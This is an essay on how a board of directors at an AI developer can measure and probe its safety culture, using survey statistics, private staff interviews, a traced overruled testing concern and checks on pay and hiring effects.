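
| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are yes | 45 ÷ 72 | 62.5% |
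| Usual 95% margin of error | 1.96 × √(0.625 × 0.375 ÷ 72) | ±11.2 points |
| Correction for a small population | √((120 − 72) ÷ (120 − 1)) | 0.635 |
| Corrected margin, if silence is random | 11.2 × 0.635 | ±7.1 points |
| True share if all 48 silent people would say no | 45 ÷ 120 | 37.5% |
| True share if all 48 would say yes | (45 + 48) ÷ 120 | 77.5% |
| Company average, if 86% of the other 2,880 say yes | (0.86 × 2,880 + 0.625 × 120) ÷ 3,000 | 85% |

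The correction makes the margin smaller because the firm has heard from most of the group. A report to the board might put the share at 62.5%, give or take seven points, or roughly 55% to 70%. That range is valid only if the 48 people who didn't answer are like those who did. People who fear for their careers have a reason to stay silent, as the Baker Panel knew when it surveyed BP's refineries. Without assuming that the two groups are alike, the directors know only that the share is between 37.5% and 77.5%.

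The directors still know that at least 27 people whose job is to find dangers think delaying a launch would damage their careers. They also know that the safety teams would be less confident than the rest of the company even if all 48 people who did not answer had said yes.

The company average hides both facts, and would still be almost 83% if everyone in the safety teams had said no. Hopkins advises anyone who hears about a culture to ask which group it belongs to. Totals of hotline calls have a similar problem. One director told Tapestry Networks that the total can stay constant while calls rise sharply in one place and fall in another.

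The board can narrow the range by having the firm follow up with staff who didn't reply. The firm would need to record who replied, separately from their answers, and tell staff beforehand. Suppose it interviews a random 16 of the 48 who didn't reply, and five say they could delay a launch. That suggests 15 of the 48 would say yes, which with the original 45 makes 60 out of 120, or 50%. The margin of error is about seven and a half points, so the true share is probably between 42% and 58%. The calculation assumes that all 16 agree to talk and answer honestly, which is optimistic, but even a rough estimate would help the board.

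### Sixty hours

The survey measures what people expect would happen to them if they tried to delay something, and some may never have tried. The board also needs to know what happened to those who did. In the programme below, a committee of three non-executive directors does most of the work. The hours are estimates for each member.

| When | What each member does | Hours | Technical help |
|---|---|---|---|
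| January | Helps choose the outside expert, the assessors and the survey questions | 5 | Yes, to choose the expert |
| February and September | Meets 12 safety staff privately over the two months | 14 | No |
| March | Reads the survey results by team and orders the follow-up | 3 | A statistician, but no AI expert |
| April to June | Traces one overruled concern with the expert and discusses the other two | 14 | Yes, throughout |
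| June to August | Settles the scope of an independent assessment, meets the assessors without management and reads their report | 8 | Yes, at least one assessor must understand model testing |
| Every quarter | Reads staff's safety reports and an outside interviewer's notes on leavers, and calls one leaver | 10 | Sometimes |
| October | Checks the pay and promotion of people who objected and of people who overruled them | 2 | No |
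| November | Decides with the full board what to change | 4 | Yes, the expert attends |

The total is 60 hours, about a quarter of the time an average public-company director spends on all board work. A member would have to spend more days on the company's work or drop other duties. The other directors would need only a few hours to read the findings and attend the November meeting.

The private meetings are the simplest step. If the three members see different people, they will meet 36 of the 120 safety staff in a year. The committee should choose these staff at random. Woodrum complains in *Boards and Company Culture* that visiting directors mostly hear "well-choreographed presentations" from a few senior executives. The committee should also promise the staff that their managers won't learn what they said. A director told Tapestry Networks that a compliance chief will say more in a private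 session, knowing that it won't "blow up in their face".

Directors disagree about whether such contact is worth the time. Most of those who spoke to Tapestry Networks wanted more of it, and one used to walk into the company's shops unannounced as a customer. But another thought that "you won't get anything from site visits anyway" and preferred data. AICD's *Getting to the heart of company culture* reports a similar view, that judging a large organisation from a few visits is dangerous. Deloitte adds that a director visiting a plant may notice disrepair but is unlikely to notice that the culture is deteriorating.

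It would be more useful for a director to ask each person about the last safety concern they decided not to raise, and why, than to ask whether they feel able to speak up, which will mostly produce opinions. One director at a meeting held by Tapestry Networks (2021) said that a company's deepest culture consists of "the things we never discuss". Asking about a specific decision can help uncover these unwritten rules, because staff can usually remember the last time they followed one even though they may not be able to describe it.

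The independent assessment can use the nuclear industry's methods, but before it starts, the board should set aside money to fix any problems the assessors find. Hill and Shapira describe a case in which a Delaware judge criticised directors who had paid a law firm to find weaknesses in their compliance programme and then did nothing to fix them.

October's task is short because the company already has the records. Langevoort (2018), in *Caremark and Compliance*, identifies selection, promotion and pay decisions as a way to influence a company's appetite for risk. If everyone who overruled a tester got promoted and none of the testers did, the committee should find out why.

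### Tracing an overruled concern

The committee first asks the safety teams, not their managers, for a list of every concern that managers overruled in the past year. It picks the one that staff consider most serious, the one that managers closed fastest, and one at random. The committee can learn from these three cases how bad decisions happen, but not how often managers make them.

Suppose one case began on 3 March, when a tester wrote that a test of dangerous biological knowledge had allowed the model only one attempt at each question, although a criminal could try 50 times. On 5 March the head of testing replied that earlier models had barely improved with more attempts and that repeating the test would take nine days. The company launched the model on 14 March, as planned.

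A lay director can learn a lot from this correspondence and a few interviews. The tester got a prompt, polite answer with reasons. But a new test started on 5 March would have finished on launch day, so considering the results would have delayed the launch by only a day or two. The director can also ask whether the head of testing had a bonus that depended on the launch, whether anyone checked the claim about earlier models, and how the tester's next performance review went.

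The director can't tell whether the claim about earlier models was true or whether it applied to this one. The expert should first judge the decision using only what the head of testing knew on 5 March, and write down the conclusion. The expert should then repeat the test with 50 attempts. If the expert repeated the test first, a bad result would make the original decision look more careless than it was.

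If the model's score barely changes, the head of testing was right, though perhaps only by luck if nobody had checked. If the score rises above the level at which the safety framework requires extra safeguards, the company has released a model without protection it had promised. The committee would have to tell management at once rather than wait for the November meeting. It would also want to know who else had accepted the argument about earlier models, because a courteous and well-documented process had produced a dangerous result.

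The expert needs access to the model and must have no financial interest in the company. Since AI researchers disagree about what makes a test adequate, the committee should also ask the expert how a competent colleague might defend the opposite view. If that defence is strong, the directors can still fairly criticise how the people involved behaved, but they shouldn't claim to know who was right.

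### What makes AI developers harder to read

AI developers hire quickly, which can hide a decline in confidence. Suppose that 28 people in a safety team of 40, or 70%, say they could delay a launch. A year later the team has 80 members. Only 20 of the original 40 now say this, but 36 of the 40 newcomers do, and most of them have never been through a difficult launch. The overall score is still 70%, or 56 out of 80, so the directors would see no change even though confidence among the original members had fallen to 50%. Directors should ask for results by length of service.

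Departures can even raise the survey score. *Unsafe at any AUC* notes that leading AI experts can choose their employer and do move if they think a company isn't serious about safety. In the invented company's survey, 27 people said they couldn't safely delay a launch. If 12 of them resigned and nobody else changed their answer, the share saying they could would rise from 62.5% to 75%. The exit interviews are partly meant to catch this.

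Many employees also own shares or options, often worth far more than their salary. A tester who delays a launch may therefore lose money, as may their colleagues, even if no manager would retaliate. A survey about careers and retaliation won't detect this pressure, so interviewers should ask about it directly in the follow-up interviews.

Directors may have the same conflict. Hill and Shapira argue that directors paid largely in stock benefit from profits and can escape blame if they don't know how the company made them. Wells Fargo's board supposedly didn't know that the bank had fired 5,300 employees for sales violations until the number became public. An AI developer could pay its safety committee members in cash, though it would have to find good candidates willing to give up the shares.

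Secrecy between teams can also hide problems. Developers restrict who may know about unreleased models, often for good security reasons, so a tester may see one worrying result and never learn that another team has found something similar. Each team can honestly report that its own problem looked minor. An assessor who interviews the teams separately, and isn't allowed to tell one what another said, could also wrongly conclude that the problems are minor. At least one assessor and one director therefore need permission to see everything. The company should also confirm in writing that confidentiality agreements don't stop current or former staff from talking to either of them.

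A sense of mission may be the hardest distortion to correct. On the Oxford Law Blogs (2016), Langevoort warned boards that it is too easy to see "good people working hard at difficult jobs" and assume that the culture is good. AI developers have many such people, and some joined because they worry about the technology. They may believe everything in the company's safety framework and still rush their work.

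Some employees may rush because they think the world will be safer if their company stays ahead of less careful rivals. They can see delay itself as a danger, so they could truthfully say in a survey that safety comes first while treating each launch date as fixed. A director could ask them what test result would make them let a competitor go first, and whether anyone wrote that result down before testing began.
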